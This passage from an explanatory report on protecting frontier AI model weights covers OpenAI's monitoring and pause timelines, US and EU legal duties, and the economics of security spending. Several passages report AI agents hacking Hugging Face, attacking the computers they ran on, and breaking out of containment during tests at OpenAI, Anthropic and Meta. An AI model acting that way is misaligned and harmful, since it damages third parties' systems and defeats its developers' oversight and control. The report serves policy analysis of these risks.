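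OpenAI has since tightened its rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the company's monitoring system detecting worrying behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false. An hour is a short delay if an egress limit stretches a theft over months, but without such a limit it is long enough to copy a large model over a fast connection.

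Outsiders checked only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a 91-page analysis of the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of what the models had done inside its network, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

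Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that, during tests, their models had hacked real systems belonging to third parties. These incidents show that the models were poorly contained, but they don't show that an outsider came close to accessing either company's weights.

The October flaw could make distillation cheaper. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually hide the full text because it is valuable for training a competitor. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that researchers at Xint found a way to move records of this reasoning between OpenAI's models.

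### What researchers consider unsolved

The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority, above any technical problem. This makes sense if no company can keep out the most capable states by itself. A government can threaten sanctions or retaliation, but the threat works only if the government can discover who was responsible, and a successful theft of weights may leave no public trace.

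Sharing information about threats and incidents came second. Intelligence agencies may know that a hacking group is targeting AI companies but be unable to warn them because the information is secret. Companies may also hide their own break-ins from competitors and customers. The specialists also wanted governments to help pay for security that companies "cannot justify commercially", and they wanted a way to vet staff with access to sensitive AI.

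The specialists ranked ways to assess and audit AI companies' security seventh in importance. They ranked standards for the most demanding security tests second for how much each unit of effort would achieve. Some of the researchers work at Irregular, which sells such tests, but the lack of an agreed test is a real problem because two companies can both claim strong protection and mean very different things by it.

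Planning for AI systems that attack the computers they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. OpenAI's agents attacked the computers they were running on in July, the month the agenda appeared. Most defences for weights assume a human thief, who works slowly and may fear prison. An AI agent with access to a developer's network can try thousands of approaches in a weekend, and criminal penalties don't deter it.

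### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now deal directly with the weights of the most capable models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Main developers covered | Revenue above $500 million a year and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
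| Duty to protect weights | Publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights | Much the same | Decide which attackers to stop, and use measures that can stop them |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious security breach, including theft of weights |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

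California requires a large developer to explain how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The developer chooses the level of protection but must then follow the plan it published. This gives developers a reason to keep their plans vague, because a company that promises only "appropriate" security is harder to fine than one that promises to stop organised criminals.

California's reporting rule has a large gap because it counts theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied Astra's weights and kept them secret, OpenAI would probably have nothing to report under this part of the law until someone was hurt or killed. The 15-day reporting deadline would matter little by then, since nobody can retrieve the weights.

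New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule in 2025. It covered theft or accidental release of weights that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, even if no one had been injured yet. Amendments in 2026 brought the law much closer to California's, although New York kept its shorter deadline. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028, which California doesn't require and which could at least establish whether a company follows its published plan.

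The European rules are more demanding. The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models, and the Code of Practice explains one way to provide it. Companies that sign the Code must consider outside attackers without state backing, insiders and any other attackers they expect. They must record every device and place that holds the weights, encrypt the weights, and restrict who can use them. In May, OpenAI described its protections under four headings that closely match those in the Code. Its public document is a summary, so OpenAI may have named the attackers it expects in the full version for regulators.

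The Code also exempts a model from these security measures if people can already download a more capable one, since stealing the weaker model would add little risk. Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act's basic duties apply to all five companies for models they offer in the EU, but a company that hasn't signed must show in another way that it complies.

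In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced the Frontier Act. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the bill would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would not set a standard for protecting the model's weights.

In January 2025 the Biden administration also issued a rule that would have required an export licence to send the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most countries. It exempted open-weight models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. No replacement covering weights is known to be in force, and later debate has mostly been about chips and distillation. A licence requirement would restrict where developers store their weights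 and whom they give them to, but it wouldn't prevent theft.

### Who pays for security?

A developer loses sales if someone steals its model, but other people bear much of the harm if the thief uses it for hacking or weapons. The developer therefore has a reason to buy some security, though less than would be best for everyone. Suppose a measure costs c and lowers the chance of theft by d. If a theft would cost the developer L and everyone else H, the measure is worth buying for the developer when

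d × L > c

but worth buying for society when

d × (L + H) > c

In the earlier example, a leak on release day costs the developer $800 million. If the leak also did $5 billion of harm to others, a measure that lowers the chance of theft by 3 percentage points would be worth $24 million to the developer and $174 million to society as a whole. If the measure costs $50 million, the developer has no financial reason to buy it, even though it is worth more than three times that much to society.

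The gap is probably widest for secret theft by a state. A public leak gives customers a free copy, which hurts the developer at once. A spy agency that keeps the weights to itself takes no customers away, so L may be small even when H is very large. This fits the companies' stated aims, which are firmest about criminals and weakest about states, but it doesn't prove that money explains those aims, because states are also much harder to stop.

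Fines could narrow the gap, but American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum under California's definition of a large developer. Adding the whole fine to L in the example would raise the value of the measure by only $30,000. A European fine of 3% of turnover would matter far more to a large company.

Security also slows research. OpenAI said its new protections had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. Much of this was meant to contain the models rather than protect their weights, but stricter isolation does both. If the pause delayed OpenAI's next model by two weeks, it would shorten a four-month lead over open-weight models by more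 than a tenth.

The developers reply that one company can't solve the problem alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops to improve its protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Google DeepMind says that whether it adopts some measures may depend on whether its competitors do too. The companies can also point out that they have spent money on security without a law forcing them to. OpenAI did so when it paused work on Astra, although that followed a very public failure.

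The reply is partly right. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a thief has an independent 10% chance of stealing each one in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 27%. If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 20%, because the thief can still try the other two. If all three cut their risk to 1%, it falls to 3%.

In this example, a company that acts alone still prevents some thefts, and it would prevent more if it had the best model. The argument explains why a company might hesitate to be the only one paying for SL4, but doesn't show that doing so would be pointless. It better supports a common minimum standard, and Anthropic says that having outside bodies oversee all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations. California and New York haven't set such a minimum, and instead require each large developer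 to follow a plan that it wrote itself.
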